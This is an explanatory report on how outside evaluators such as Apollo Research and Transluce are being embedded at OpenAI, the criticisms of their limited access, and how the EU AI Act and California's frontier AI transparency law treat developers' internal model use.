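Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its access, but it cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

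Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objects in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies in the same article that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Hendrycks and colleagues write that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown software flaw, such as one in Slack, so a foreign government might read messages that the official assessors cannot.

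The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 operations of training computation. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model, and it gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. But the Act covers models that companies place on the European market, so it may not apply to a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

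California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from that use. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's risks, but the law does not require them to use any.
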